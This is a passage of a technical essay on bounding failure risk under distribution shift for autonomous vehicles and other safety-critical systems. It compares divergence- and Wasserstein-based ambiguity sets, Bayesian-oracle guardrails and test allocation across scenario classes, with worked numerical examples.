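For a risk bound, the system is already fixed, so the team only has to find the worst distribution. Distributionally robust optimization also searches over decisions, looking for the one with the best worst case. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey the field in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* and trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand.

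The ambiguity set doesn't depend on $F$, so after a software update the team can compute a new worst case from the same logs, as long as other road users respond to the new version as they did to the old one. However, the set must also allow for estimation errors unrelated to failure.

### Four distances and their inequalities

To keep the formulas short, suppose that the simulation and system-model errors are zero, so the team knows $\hat{P}(F)$ exactly.

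A total variation distance of at most $\delta$ adds at most $\delta$ to the risk:

$$P(F) \le \hat{P}(F) + \delta$$

This holds even if $\hat{P}$ leaves out some real scenarios. Kuhn and colleagues relate the distance to a model of contaminated data, in which a fraction of the sample comes from an arbitrary unknown source. If harm ranges from 0 to $M$, the added term is $\delta M$, so the bound requires a known maximum harm.

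The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the logarithm of the density ratio, averaged over real scenarios:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat{P}) = \int p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{\hat{p}(x)}\,dx$$

By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of at most $\kappa$ keeps the total variation distance below $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$, and the previous bound then applies. But this route wastes information. It's better to sort all scenarios into two bins, failure and no failure. Merging scenarios into bins can't increase the divergence, so the two failure probabilities must satisfy

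$$P(F)\ln\frac{P(F)}{\hat{P}(F)} + \bigl(1-P(F)\bigr)\ln\frac{1-P(F)}{1-\hat{P}(F)} \;\le\; \kappa$$

The bound is the largest $P(F)$ that does so, which a computer finds at once by trial and error.

The chi-square divergence averages the squared deviation of the density ratio from 1, this time over estimated scenarios:

$$\chi^2(P,\hat{P}) = \int \left(\frac{p(x)}{\hat{p}(x)}-1\right)^2 \hat{p}(x)\,dx$$

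The difference $P(F)-\hat{P}(F)$ is the average, under $\hat{P}$, of this deviation times $f(x)-\hat{P}(F)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the square of such an average to the product of the two mean squares. One is the divergence and the other is the variance of $f$, which is at most $\hat{P}(F)$. Hence

$$P(F) \le \hat{P}(F) + \sqrt{\chi^2\,\hat{P}(F)}$$

The added term now shrinks with the estimated risk, but only in proportion to the square root of that risk. If harm can take values other than 0 and 1, the variance of the harm replaces $\hat{P}(F)$ under the root and must be finite.

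If the density ratio is at most $c$ for every failure scenario, then we get the multiplicative bound $P(F) \le c\,\hat{P}(F)$. Both divergences, like the ratio, become infinite if reality contains scenarios to which $\hat{P}$ assigns zero probability.

### One estimated risk, several worst cases

Suppose the estimated risk is $10^{-6}$. The middle column of the table gives the worst case for a radius of 0.01, or for a cap of 1.1. The last column gives the radius at which the worst case is $10^{-5}$, ten times the estimate.

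| Measure of error in the estimate | Worst case at 0.01 (cap: 1.1) | Radius for a worst case of 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Kullback–Leibler, through Pinsker | 7.1 × 10⁻² | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Kullback–Leibler, two bins | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Chi-square | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Density-ratio cap | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 |

The worst cases differ so much because the distances weight the underestimation of a rare event very differently. Making a one-in-a-million failure 10,000 times as likely changes the distribution by only 0.01 in total variation, but by about 100 in chi-square, because the ratio enters as a square. A chi-square limit of 0.01 allows the failure to become only 101 times as likely.

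The cap gives by far the best bound, though the set of distributions it allows isn't simply the smallest. A distribution can satisfy a cap of 1.1 everywhere and still be 0.09 away from $\hat{P}$ in total variation, which is nine times the radius in the first row. The cap allows large errors about ordinary driving and rules out only large underestimates, which are the errors that matter here.

The order of the two distributions in the Kullback–Leibler divergence also matters, and Kuhn and colleagues define a separate ambiguity set for each order. If the team limits $\mathrm{KL}(\hat{P},P)$ to 0.01 instead of $\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat{P})$, the worst case rises from $1.6\times10^{-3}$ to $1.0\times10^{-2}$, which is no better than the worst case under total variation.

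According to results in the same survey, keeping the failure probability below a threshold for every distribution in a divergence set is equivalent to keeping it below a stricter threshold under $\hat{P}$ alone. For a chi-square radius of 0.01 and a threshold of $10^{-6}$, the simulated risk would have to be about $10^{-10}$. For a Kullback–Leibler radius of the same size, it would have to be around $10^{-4349}$, which no simulation can show. For total variation, even a simulated risk of zero would not be enough.

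### What a radius costs in data

The table alone isn't enough reason to pick the cap, because some radii are harder to justify than others, and a radius chosen without evidence is an assumption.

Total variation is the easiest to justify if scenarios fall into $k$ classes and the team is content to know the class frequencies. With $n$ independent logged scenarios, the average distance between the observed and true frequencies is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt{k/n}$. Replacing one scenario changes the distance by at most $1/n$, which keeps it close to its average, and so with confidence $1-\alpha$

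$$\delta \;\le\; \frac12\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 classes and 95% confidence, a radius of 0.01 takes about 2.9 million scenarios, and the radius of $9\times10^{-6}$ in the last column takes 3.6 trillion.

Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review*, report an approximate formula for the divergence radii when there are finitely many classes. With $k$ classes and $n$ scenarios, the Kullback–Leibler radius is the chi-square quantile with $k-1$ degrees of freedom divided by $2n$, and the chi-square radius is twice as large. For 1,000 classes, the 95% quantile is about 1,074, so a radius of 0.01 requires about 54,000 scenarios for Kullback–Leibler and about 107,000 for chi-square. Both counts look small next to 2.9 million.

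The formula is reliable only when every class has enough examples. If failures come from a class that makes up one in a million scenarios, nine out of ten samples of 107,000 scenarios contain no example of it. The observed frequency is then zero and the true chi-square divergence is infinite, whatever the formula gives. Reaching the radii in the last column would take about 38 million scenarios for Kullback–Leibler and 13 million for chi-square. Samples that large would contain a dozen or more examples of the class, so the approximation starts to be reasonable.

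A cap on how common a class of scenarios can be has to be based on logged examples of that class. To show with 95% confidence that a class is at most 1.1 times as common as in the log, a team needs about 300 examples of it, which means logging about 300 million scenarios if the class makes up one in a million. Even then, the log may have the wrong mix of scenarios within the class.

Direct testing needs far fewer scenarios if the goal is a single number for a single version of the software. About 300,000 real scenarios without a failure show that the risk is below $10^{-5}$ with 95% confidence. The extra millions of scenarios give a team a set it can reuse for the next version.

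The problem is worse when scenarios are not grouped into classes. Many teams use the raw log as $\hat{P}$, giving each recorded scenario a probability of $1/n$. But the gap between two cars, for example, is a continuous quantity, so the chance of meeting exactly the recorded gap again is zero. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) point out in *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* that a Kullback–Leibler set around the raw log therefore contains a continuous true distribution with probability 0. Total variation does no better, because the distance between the log and any continuous distribution is exactly 1, however long the log is.

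### Distances that take similarity into account

Unlike these measures, the Wasserstein distance reflects that a gap of 10.0 metres is almost the same as a gap of 10.1 metres. If the estimated distribution were a heap of sand to be reshaped into the true one, the distance would be the average length a grain travels under the plan that minimises that average. If every real gap is half a metre shorter than its counterpart in the estimate, the Wasserstein distance is half a metre. When scenarios have several parameters, the team must also decide how many metres of gap count as much as one metre per second of speed, and the radius depends on that choice.

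For the risk bound, the harm has to change gradually. Suppose that moving a scenario by a distance $s$ never changes the harm by more than $Ls$. The number $L$ is called the Lipschitz constant. Moving the sand by an average of $\rho$ then changes the average harm by at most $L\rho$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f(x)] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[f(x)] + L\rho$$

In *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) turn this inequality into a certificate for neural networks. They limit the rise in average loss by multiplying the size of the input shift by two constants, one for how fast the loss changes with the network's output and one for how fast the output changes with the input. Existing network verification tools can give an upper limit on the second constant. If the constants are 1 and 5 and the inputs shift by at most 0.01, the average loss rises by at most 0.05.

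The certificate depends on strong assumptions, which the paper lists. It allows the frequencies of inputs to change, but requires the relation between an input and the correct output to stay the same. That requirement could fail to hold if a log records gap and speed but not road surface, because the same gap and speed would be more dangerous in a wetter season. The certificate also doesn't supply the radius, which must be a design choice or a valid confidence limit. Gokavarapu and colleagues don't commit to one formula for the radius because the right one depends on the number of dimensions and how heavy the tails are. The bound starts from the true average loss on the original distribution, so estimating that loss from a finite test set adds another term.

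### When harm is either 0 or 1

A crash indicator jumps from 0 to 1. Suppose a car crashes whenever another vehicle cuts in 5 metres or less ahead, and the estimate puts 1% of cut-ins at 5.001 metres and none closer. Moving that 1% a millimetre closer raises the failure probability from zero to 1%, but the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is only a hundredth of a millimetre. If the 1% started nearer to 5 metres, the distance could be smaller still and the rise would be the same, so no finite $L$ can bound the ratio of the rise to the distance.

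The repair is to count near-failures in the estimate. Let $F^r$ be the failure set enlarged by $r$, so that it includes every scenario within distance $r$ of a failure. Then

$$P(F) \;\le\; \hat{P}(F^r) + \frac{\rho}{r}$$

To see why, pair each real scenario with the estimated one that the best transport plan assigns to it. If the real scenario is a failure, its partner is either in $F^r$ or more than $r$ away. The average distance within pairs is at most $\rho$, so by Markov's inequality at most a fraction $\rho/r$ of the pairs are more than $r$ apart. Campi, Caré and colleagues prove a bound of this form in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025), where an imaginary adversary may move every scenario by up to $r$.

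A large $r$ makes the second term small but counts many harmless scenarios as failures. Suppose the estimated failure probability is $10^{-6}$ and each extra metre of enlargement makes it ten times larger. With a Wasserstein radius of one millimetre, the best choice is an enlargement of about 2 metres:

$$10^{-4} + \frac{0.001}{2} = 6\times10^{-4}$$

An average error of one millimetre raises the bound to 600 times the estimate. Keeping the bound below $10^{-5}$ would require a radius under 4 micrometres, which is unrealistically small for distances between cars. As with total variation, the problem is that a limit on the average still lets an adversary leave nearly all scenarios where they are and move a few far enough to reach the failure set.

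*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) uses the result of Campi and colleagues to predict where a moving system can go. The method computes a region for each time step from recorded trajectories and bounds the probability that a new trajectory is outside the region for at least one step. To allow for a change in distribution, it fits the regions so that they would also contain copies of the recorded trajectories shifted by up to a distance $R$, and it adds the Wasserstein radius divided by $R$ to the bound. The method assumes that the trajectories are independent and that the optimisation problem has a single solution.

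In one simulation, they fitted regions to 1,000 trajectories of 25 steps and tested them on 3,000 trajectories from a slightly different distribution, within a Wasserstein radius of 0.0243. The observed rate of leaving the regions stayed below the bound for all three region shapes. At that radius, though, keeping the added term below 1% requires $R$ to be at least 2.43. In their first experiment with the same system, all starting points lay within 0.6 of the origin along each axis. Regions that allow for shifts of 2.43 would be far too large to be informative, so the method seems better suited to tolerances of several percent than to rare failures.

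### Limiting the largest shift

The added term disappears if the radius limits how far any scenario has to move, not just the average. This is the ∞-Wasserstein distance. If it is at most $\beta$, every real failure has a partner within $\beta$ of the failure set, and

$$P(F) \le \hat{P}(F^{\beta})$$

In the cut-in example, limiting the largest shift to half a metre gives a bound of $3.2\times10^{-6}$, about 190 times smaller than the bound from limiting the average shift to one millimetre.

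*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this inequality to build a safety filter for robots. The filter runs an ordinary controller for as long as possible, then switches to a cautious backup. For each possible switching time, it simulates 1,000 futures from the estimated distribution and counts a future as a failure if the safety margin falls below $\beta$ times a Lipschitz constant. It then computes an exact binomial upper limit on the failure probability and picks the latest switching time for which this limit is low enough.

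The filter kept a simple simulated vehicle safe among obstacles when it started from 24 of 25 points, compared with 4 for an earlier version that ignores the ambiguity. For a simulated F-16 flying through a canyon, safe runs rose from 40% to 88%. The comparison with the simple vehicle allowed a failure probability of 10%, which is far above $10^{-6}$. The guarantee also applies to only one switching decision at a time, so a guarantee for a whole journey would have to add up the error probabilities of all decisions.

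A more basic difficulty is that Cherenson and colleagues assume that $\beta$ is known. For the simple vehicle, they knew it because they created the estimated distribution by applying shifts of length $\beta$ to the true one. They suggest treating an unknown $\beta$ as a tuning parameter, which can make a robot cautious but doesn't prove that the bound holds. $\beta$ is hard to estimate from data because a single kind of scenario far from anything in the log, such as the mattress falling from a truck, makes the true $\beta$ large no matter how rarely it occurs.

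### Learning a distribution with many parameters

Data can justify a choice of the ordinary Wasserstein radius, but the amount of data needed rises steeply with the number of parameters. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard result, due to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, that the radius must be of order $n^{-1/\max(2,d)}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For three or more parameters this is $n^{-1/d}$.

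A cut-in might be described by six parameters, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1: the gap, the relative speed, the car's own speed, the other vehicle's sideways speed, its braking and the road's grip. A grid with cells of width 0.1 has a million cells, and there must be enough logged scenarios to estimate the probability in each part of the grid. Ignoring constant factors, a radius $\rho$ of 0.1 therefore takes about a million scenarios, a radius of 0.01 takes about a trillion, and each halving takes 64 times as much data. Even with a trillion scenarios, if the failure set is enlarged by $r = 0.1$, the added term $\rho/r$ is 0.1.

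This rate describes the worst possible distribution. Real data often concentrate in a small part of the space, and a method that uses this can give a much tighter bound. In *Efficient Distribution Learning with Error Bounds in Wasserstein Distance*, Figueiredo, Adams and Laurenti (2026) compute a radius from the data. They use one part to divide the space into regions and another to count how many samples fall into each. Exact binomial limits give a range for the true probability of each region. An optimisation program then searches for an upper limit on the distance from the estimate to any distribution within those ranges.

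On MiniBooNE, a dataset with 50 variables and about 125,000 samples, the newer limit on the Wasserstein distance is 0.53, while the standard formula gives 11.77. On an emissions dataset with 11 variables, the limits are 0.76 and 2.96, respectively. These limits have an error probability of one in a million. The newer method requires independent samples and a bounded space that the user knows in advance. The standard formula can still be better when there are few dimensions and extremely large samples.

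All the experiments use a box with sides of length 1. In 50 dimensions its longest diagonal is about 7.1, so the older limit of 11.77 is larger than the distance between any two points and rules out no distribution on the box. A limit of 0.53 does rule some out, but it is still too large to give a useful bound on rare failures. The distance here is the root mean square version, for which the added term improves to $(\rho/r)^2$. Even so, getting that term down to 1% means enlarging the failure set by 5.3, three quarters of the diagonal, and the enlarged set would contain most of the box.

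Li and colleagues avoid the slow rate by not requiring the ambiguity set to contain the new distribution. They bound the excess loss, which is how much worse a trained decision performs than the best one available for the new environment. Their bound has one term that shrinks as the set comes closer to the new distribution, another that grows with the radius because caution sacrifices some performance, and a sampling error that falls as $n^{-1/2}$ if the space is bounded. The bound helps in choosing a radius, but a system with a small excess loss can still be dangerous if every available decision is dangerous.

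They also stress that reliable learning under an arbitrary unknown shift is generally impossible. A radius calculated from a log covers only the difference between the log and the distribution that produced it. If traffic changes afterwards, the team has to add the size of that change to the radius, but can't estimate that size from the old log.

### The most pessimistic theory that remains plausible

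Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, also take a worst case, but over theories instead of over a ball. They compare the situation to a committee whose members each have a theory of the world. One of the theories is correct, but nobody knows which. The highest harm any member predicts is then a safe upper limit, and it makes sense to leave out members whose theories the data have made implausible.

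Plausibility here means a theory's posterior probability, which is its prior weight updated by how well it predicted the data. The rule ranks theories by this probability and keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, the bound holds at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$.

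The proof uses the fact that, under Bayesian updating, one divided by the posterior probability of the true theory never increases on average. The chance that this posterior ever drops below $\delta$ times its prior is therefore at most $\delta$. As long as it doesn't drop that far, the rule keeps the true theory. Unlike the sampling results above, this argument doesn't require independent data.

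The same idea applies to the expected risk if each theory is a candidate scenario distribution and harm means a failure in the next scenario. Suppose a vehicle fails only in one rare class of scenarios. The class makes up one in a million scenarios under one theory and ten in a million under the other, and the two theories have equal prior weight. For 95% confidence, $\alpha$ must be just below 0.025. If the log contains no example of the class, the rule drops the more pessimistic theory after about 410,000 scenarios. The bound is $10^{-5}$ until then and $10^{-6}$ afterwards.

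If the true figure is five in a million, neither theory is correct and the theory method's guarantee doesn't apply. Bengio and colleagues require the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior weight, and they describe relaxing this requirement as an open problem. A ball around the log doesn't have this requirement, but it needs far more data to give a useful bound. The theory method needs little data with two candidates because the list already excludes almost every other possibility.

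The paper also has a simpler result for data drawn independently from a fixed distribution. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm gives a valid upper limit. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so a team can't use it to tell whether the limit is valid yet.

The rules were tested in a small game. An agent chooses among ten options with unknown rewards, and the game ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold. The 1,024 possible theories have equal prior weight. A guardrail blocks any option whose worst plausible probability of explosion is too high. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail blocked few options and explosions were frequent. With $\alpha$ close to 0, explosions were rare, but the guardrail blocked almost every option and the agent earned little reward.

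A 95% guarantee in this game requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range. Longer lists of theories require an even smaller $\alpha$, because each theory starts with less prior weight. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit this overcaution. For realistic theories, they expect to estimate the posterior with a neural network, but the bound doesn't yet include the network's errors.

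## Scenario classes with uncertain frequencies

An ambiguity set around the whole scenario distribution has to allow for every kind of error in that distribution, including many that have nothing to do with failure. If engineers can divide the scenarios into classes that don't overlap and can sample realistically within each class, only the class frequencies remain uncertain. They can then allocate tests among the classes so that errors in these frequencies have little effect on the bound on expected harm.

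Nuclear engineers have grouped scenarios into classes for decades. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down when temperature, pressure or neutron flux leaves the safe range. Each incident that requires a shutdown is called a demand, and demands are classed by type of incident. For the British power station Sizewell B, engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support the claim that the software fails on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The usual calculation for such a claim, which also appears in the safety standard IEC 61508, assumes that the tests contain each class in its real proportion. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) removes that assumption.

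### A bound for tests in the wrong proportions

Suppose class $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of real use, and the system fails in an unknown fraction $q_i$ of its scenarios. The expected risk is $R=\sum_i p_i q_i$. The team runs $n_i$ independent tests in class $i$, and the system passes all of them. (After a failure, engineers would correct the software and start again from zero.) The probability of passing everything is

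$$\prod_i (1-q_i)^{n_i}$$

If some combination of failure rates makes this probability smaller than $\alpha$, the team can reject that combination with confidence $1-\alpha$. The risk bound is the largest $R$ among the combinations that remain. Since $1-q \le e^{-q}$, all of them satisfy

$$\sum_i n_i q_i \le \ln(1/\alpha)$$

The right-hand side is about 3.0 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. Writing each term of $R$ as $(p_i/n_i)\times n_i q_i$ then gives the bound:

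$$R \;\le\; \max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln(1/\alpha)$$

Bishop and Povyakalo explain the maximum by treating each class as a bin to fill with risk that the tests could miss. Bin $i$ holds at most $p_i$, because a class can't contribute more risk than its own frequency. Each unit of risk in bin $i$ uses $n_i/p_i$ of a total allowance of $\ln(1/\alpha)$. Filling the bins in increasing order of $n_i/p_i$, starting with the class that has the fewest tests relative to its frequency, therefore maximizes the total risk.

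If the class with the fewest tests relative to its frequency has at least $\ln(1/\alpha)$ tests (three for 95% confidence, five for 99%), the adversary reaches its limit before using up that class's frequency, and the formula gives the most harm the adversary can cause. With fewer tests, the formula still holds but is too pessimistic. A class without tests places no limit on the adversary, so its whole frequency goes into the bound.

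If the tests have the right proportions, $p_i/n_i$ equals $1/N$ for every class, where $N$ is the total number of tests, and the bound is the familiar $\ln(1/\alpha)/N$. Otherwise the bound is larger by the scale factor

$$S = \max_i \frac{p_i}{\hat{p}_i}$$

where $\hat{p}_i = n_i/N$ is the share of tests in class $i$. This is the density ratio again, with classes in place of single scenarios. It is the same at every confidence level.

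### Six tests in one class

The paper's example has 3,000 tests in five classes. The last two columns show what happens if the real frequency of a class is 0.1 higher than its share of the tests.

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share plus 0.1 | Scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.178 | 2.28 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.280 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.340 | 1.42 |
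| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 1.20 |

If the shares are right, the 95% bound is 3.0/3,000, or about 10⁻³. If class 3's true frequency is instead 0.102, with the increase taken from class 5, the bound rises 51-fold to 0.051. Solving numerically without the exponential approximation gives 0.040.

The figure of 0.040 is justified because a system that fails in 39% of class 3 scenarios and in no others has that risk. Such a system would pass all six class 3 tests one time in 20, and the 2,994 tests in the other classes can't reveal the fault.

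The scale factor also amounts to a loss of tests. The 3,000 tests support the same bound as 3,000/51, or about 59, tests with the right proportions. A team would assemble such a set by keeping all six tests from class 3 and discarding most of the others. Keith Miller and colleagues recommended discarding tests in 1992, in a Bayesian setting, and Bishop and Povyakalo formally justify doing so for confidence bounds.

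They also show that a rival formula by Wolfgang Ehrenberger can be unsafe. The formula replaces the maximum of $p_i/n_i$ with an average weighted by the frequencies $p_i$. In the example, it gives about 0.006, less than a sixth of the true bound. (The paper prints 0.00207, which seems to omit the factor $\ln 20$.) Averaging would be reasonable if failures were spread over the classes in a known way, but a single class can contain all the failures.

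### Extra tests as protection

To protect against an error of $\Delta p$ in the frequency of a class, the team adds $N\Delta p$ tests to that class. With $N = 3{,}000$ tests and $\Delta p = 0.1$, this means 300 extra tests.

| Test plan | Total tests | Worst bound if any one class is underestimated by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,000 | 5.1 × 10⁻² |
| 300 more in class 3 | 3,300 | 2.28 × 10⁻³ |
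| 300 more in every class | 4,500 | 1.00 × 10⁻³ |

With 306 tests, class 3 can have a frequency of 0.102 without raising the original bound. The worst case is now an error in the frequency of class 1, which gives a bound of $0.178/234 \times \ln 20 = 2.28\times10^{-3}$. The paper prints 2.2279 × 10⁻³, which is evidently a misprint because the text correctly gives the increase as a factor of 2.3. Adding 300 tests to every class restores the original bound whichever class is underestimated.

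The first 300 extra tests increase testing by 10% and reduce the worst case by a factor of 22. The other 1,200 reduce it by a further factor of 2.3. Padding all $m$ classes increases the number of tests by a fraction $m\,\Delta p$, which is 50% here but would be 10% for 1,000 classes with an error of $\Delta p = 0.0001$ each.

A simpler rule sets a minimum number of tests per class. Bishop and Povyakalo consider a minimum of five tests in each of 50 very rare classes, which adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed to show a failure probability below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence. The bound then holds as long as none of these classes has a real frequency above roughly 0.1%.

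A team that knows nothing about the frequencies can still get a bound by testing each class as if it made up all of real use. For five classes and a bound of 10⁻³ at 95% confidence, that takes about 3,000 tests per class, or 15,000 in total. Not knowing the frequencies therefore multiplies the number of tests by the number of classes, which is practical for five classes but not for a million.

Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, looked for test plans with a similar property in program code. In one example, a program has two branches of equal length, and 99% of the test runs take the first. If real use splits evenly between the branches, the bound rises about 17-fold. If the tests had been split evenly, no split in real use would have raised the bound. That result assumes that a fault is equally likely in every line of code, so a loss in one branch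 can cancel a gain in the other. The later bound does not assume this and has to allow for the worst class.

### When the frequencies come from a log

The padding rule requires a limit on the error $\Delta p$, and the example simply assumes 0.1 for every class. If the frequencies come from a log of real use, the team can calculate an upper confidence limit $u_i$ for each of them. The bound increases with every $p_i$, so the limits can take the place of the true frequencies:

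$$R \;\le\; \max_i\left(\frac{u_i}{n_i}\right)\ln(1/\alpha_0)$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the error probability allotted to the tests. If the limit for class $i$ is wrong with probability at most $\alpha_i$, the union bound gives an overall confidence of at least $1-\alpha_0-\sum_i\alpha_i$. The upper limits will add up to more than 1, but the bound is still valid.

Suppose a log of 10,000 independent scenarios happens to have the same proportions as the tests, so that class 3 appears 20 times. For 95% confidence overall, the team allots 2.5% to the tests and 0.5% to each of the five frequencies. The exact binomial limit for class 3 is then 0.0035, or 1.7 times the observed frequency, and the bound is

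$$\frac{0.0035}{6}\times\ln 40 \approx 2.1\times10^{-3}$$

This is about twice the bound for known frequencies. Four more tests in class 3 reduce it to 1.3 × 10⁻³, at which point class 1 determines the bound. With a log of only 1,000 scenarios, class 3 would appear about twice. The upper limit on its frequency would be 4.6 times the observed frequency, and the bound with six tests would be 5.7 × 10⁻³. Frequencies of rare classes have large relative errors, but a rare class needs so few tests that running several times as many usually takes little extra work.

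Other methods that combine evidence from several classes allot no error probability to estimating how often each class occurs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a method that combines tests with a region proved safe, as He and colleagues propose, and divides the error probability among regions. The analysis assumes that the input distribution is known exactly, so it allots no error probability to estimating the share of real use outside the proved region.

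### Bayesian estimates of the frequencies

In *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020) treat both the class frequencies and the failure rates as uncertain. They model the frequencies with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 1, and each failure rate with a beta distribution. They update these distributions with counts from real use. Unlike the bound for failure-free tests, this method can use data that include failures.

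In one example, a web service receives 4,000 requests in five classes and fails on five of the requests. The expected failure probability is 0.00265 with the frequencies that the developers assumed before release, and 0.00249 with frequencies learned from the requests. If the developers had swapped the assumed frequencies of the least reliable class (10%) and the most reliable class (40%), they would have calculated 0.00523.

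Using the wrong scenario frequencies can double the estimated failure probability. After 4,000 observations, however, the remaining uncertainty in the frequencies contributes a standard deviation of only about 0.00003 to that probability, compared with 0.0008 from the uncertain failure rates.

These figures are expected values. A risk bound has to come from the upper tail of the distribution, which the method also provides. The tail depends on the priors. A uniform prior on a class's failure rate has the same effect as already having seen one failure and one success in that class. This matters little with five classes and thousands of requests. But with 1,000 equally common classes and four failure-free tests in each, the expected failure probability would be 1/6, whereas Bishop and Povyakalo's formula gives a 95% bound of 0.00075. The estimate is so high because using a separate uniform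 prior for each class means being nearly certain, before testing, that the average failure rate over all classes is about one half, and four tests per class are too few to overcome that assumption.

Pietrantuono and colleagues also review older experiments on how errors in the frequencies affect reliability estimates. In some, the estimates hardly changed, while in others their error grew in proportion to the error in the frequencies. Both results are possible because an error in the frequencies matters only if the failure rates differ between classes, as they did for cats and dogs. According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), OpenAI's older model GPT-4o answered 90.9% of one set of reading questions correctly and 55.2% of another. Shifting 10% of its total use from the first kind of question to the second would therefore reduce its overall accuracy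 by 3.6 percentage points.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the classes were more alike. Three language models read a web page about a chemical, list its official hazard statements and vote on the result. Chemicals with a single hazard statement form one class. With that class fixed at 20% of use, the upper end of the voting system's estimated failure probability was 6.2%. Allowing any share between 5% and 35% raised it only to 6.7%.

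### Intervals for sparse data

A single prior is hard to defend when data are few. Imprecise probability replaces it with a whole set of priors and reports the range of answers. In the version that Tunctürk and colleagues adopt, the analyst fixes only the weight $s$ of the prior. If a class appears $m$ times among $M$ logged scenarios, its estimated frequency lies between

$$\frac{m}{M+s} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{m+s}{M+s}$$

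For 20 examples among 10,000 scenarios and $s=2$, the interval runs from 0.0020 to 0.0022, while the confidence limit above, from the same counts, was 0.0035. The interval is narrower because it contains only the posterior averages for different priors. It doesn't account for the possibility that the log happened to contain too few examples, so its upper end can't serve as $u_i$ in a risk bound.

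Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues apply the same idea to representativeness, meaning how closely the mix of scenarios in a test suite matches real use. The analyst states an expected frequency $y_i$ for each class and a range for the strength $n_0$ of that belief, expressed as a number of imaginary scenarios. After $n$ real scenarios, $k_i$ of them in class $i$, the estimate is

$$\frac{n_0\,y_i + k_i}{n_0+n}$$

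Suppose experts expect a class to make up 10% of driving, and $n_0$ lies between 5 and 20. If ten logged scenarios contain no example of the class, the estimate ranges from 3.3% to 6.7%. If 1,000 scenarios contain 20 examples, it ranges from 2.04% to 2.16%. The method uses this range to calculate the total variation distance between the suite and real use, so the distance is also an interval. A wide interval means the team's conclusion depends more on the experts than on the data.

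Their numerical example is less informative than it looks. It has 32 classes and a suite of 1,600 artificial scenarios that deliberately overrepresents night, bad weather and other difficult conditions. The distance from real use is still between 0.0011 and 0.0045, which they interpret as a mismatch of less than half a percent.

For prior strengths of 5, 10 and 20, the distances are almost exactly proportional to the weight of the prior in the estimate. This would happen if the counts used to represent real use were the suite's own counts, as they appear to be. A separate log of 1,600 scenarios from the same underlying distribution would typically differ from the suite by about 0.05 by chance. The interval in the example therefore measures how far the prior pulls the estimate away from the suite. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn that a suite and an estimate of real use often come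 from the same limited data, which can hide biases common to both, and plan to address this in future work.

For a risk bound, comparing the distributions class by class is more useful than computing the total variation distance between them, because that distance can be small even when the relative error in a rare class is large.

### Frequencies built from simpler ones

Some combinations of conditions are too rare to count in a log. Wiesbrock's probabilistic ontology for automatic trains derives their frequencies from those of single conditions, such as snow or high-speed track. Weather services and railway institutes can supply these marginal frequencies, and a program combines them with the dependencies between conditions that experts have stated.

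Some dependencies are logical. Suppose it is cold 30% of the time and snows 5% of the time. If snow and temperature were independent, it would be warm and snowing 3.5% of the time. But if it never snows in warm weather, it is cold with snow 5% of the time, cold without snow 25%, and warm without snow 70%, which keeps both marginal frequencies correct.

Other dependencies are only approximate. For example, temperature roughly follows a daily curve that peaks around noon. The program looks for a joint distribution that preserves the marginal frequencies of temperature and time of day and keeps the temperature as close to the curve as possible on average. This is an optimal transport problem, like the one that defines the Wasserstein distance. Since real temperatures scatter around the curve, the modeller can add noise, and the program then adjusts the result to preserve the marginal frequencies.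 In the same way, the model makes gentle track curves more likely on high-speed lines and sharp ones more likely on urban lines.

The finished model is a Bayesian network, which generates a scenario one condition at a time, each with a probability that depends on earlier ones. In Wiesbrock's approach, the program recalculates these probabilities when engineers split a class. If engineers wrote the network by hand, they would have to enter a probability for every combination of related conditions and revise many of them after each split.

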